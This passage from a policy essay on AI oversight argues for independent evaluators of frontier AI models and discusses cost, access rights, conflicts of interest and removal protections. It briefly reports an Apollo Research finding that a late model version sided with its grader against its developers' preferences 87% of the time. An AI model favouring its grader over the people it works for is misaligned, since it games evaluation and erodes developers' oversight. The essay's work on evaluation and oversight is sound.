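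Rechecking a fifth of the work might add about $9 million a year to the $44 million evaluator's costs. A pilot that MINT Research describes suggests how some of this rechecking could work. In August, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models inside a sealed computing environment, where Google couldn't see the test questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This security added less than 5% to the computing needed. Most of the expense was legal agreements and code review, which standard contracts would probably make cheaper. The method still requires some trust in Google, because AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure.

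The second evaluator must test the same version of the model. In one OpenAI training run, Apollo Research found that a late version sided with its grader against its developers' preferences 87% of the time in one scenario, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Two honest evaluators who tested different versions could therefore get very different results. The law should require companies to keep every version an evaluator has tested. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but it wouldn't require a different IVO to carry it out.

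The most direct evidence from AI concerns access rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would have had no way of knowing it existed. In the Hugging Face investigation, the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, one of the most important questions about the incident.

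The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. Companies could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limits in its report. Companies could redact the public version only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets or national security. Government lawyers who thought a redaction went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review it, but the IVO couldn't. The bill should give the IVO the same right, because it would know best what the public was missing.

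Access ranks below assignment and back-checks here only because some companies already give evaluators a good deal of it. If they stopped, a legal right to access would become the first priority.

Limits on shareholdings and later jobs should apply to the evaluator's staff, leaders and trustees. The evidence on shares is an analogy with Congress, where members who owned bank shares were more likely to support the 2008 bank rescue. The limits should also cover shares in competitors of the company being evaluated, which AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, doesn't rule out. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Such people could evaluate other companies until they had sold, although evaluating a rival might still affect the value of their shares.

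The evidence for restricting evaluators' later jobs is weaker, since hopes of a job didn't seem to explain bank examiners' leniency. Making evaluators wait six months or a year before joining a company they have evaluated is probably enough to start with. The levy should fund their pay during the wait, or the rule will mostly deter people who can't afford to go without a salary.

Finally, evaluators should have fixed terms with each company, perhaps three years, as Italian auditors do, so that they have time to learn how the company works. They shouldn't be able to serve two terms in a row, since the hope of reappointment seems to have made both Italian auditors and American state judges more accommodating. The case for AI evaluators rests on analogy with these groups, and a field this small may have to allow exceptions at first.

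During the evaluator's term, the company should not be able to remove it, and the government should be able to do so only for a proven reason, such as false reporting, a hidden conflict of interest or persistently careless work. A failed back-check could start the process, but an honest disagreement about risk should never be enough to remove the evaluator. A court should make the final decision, or a panel whose members neither the AI companies nor the current minister can replace.
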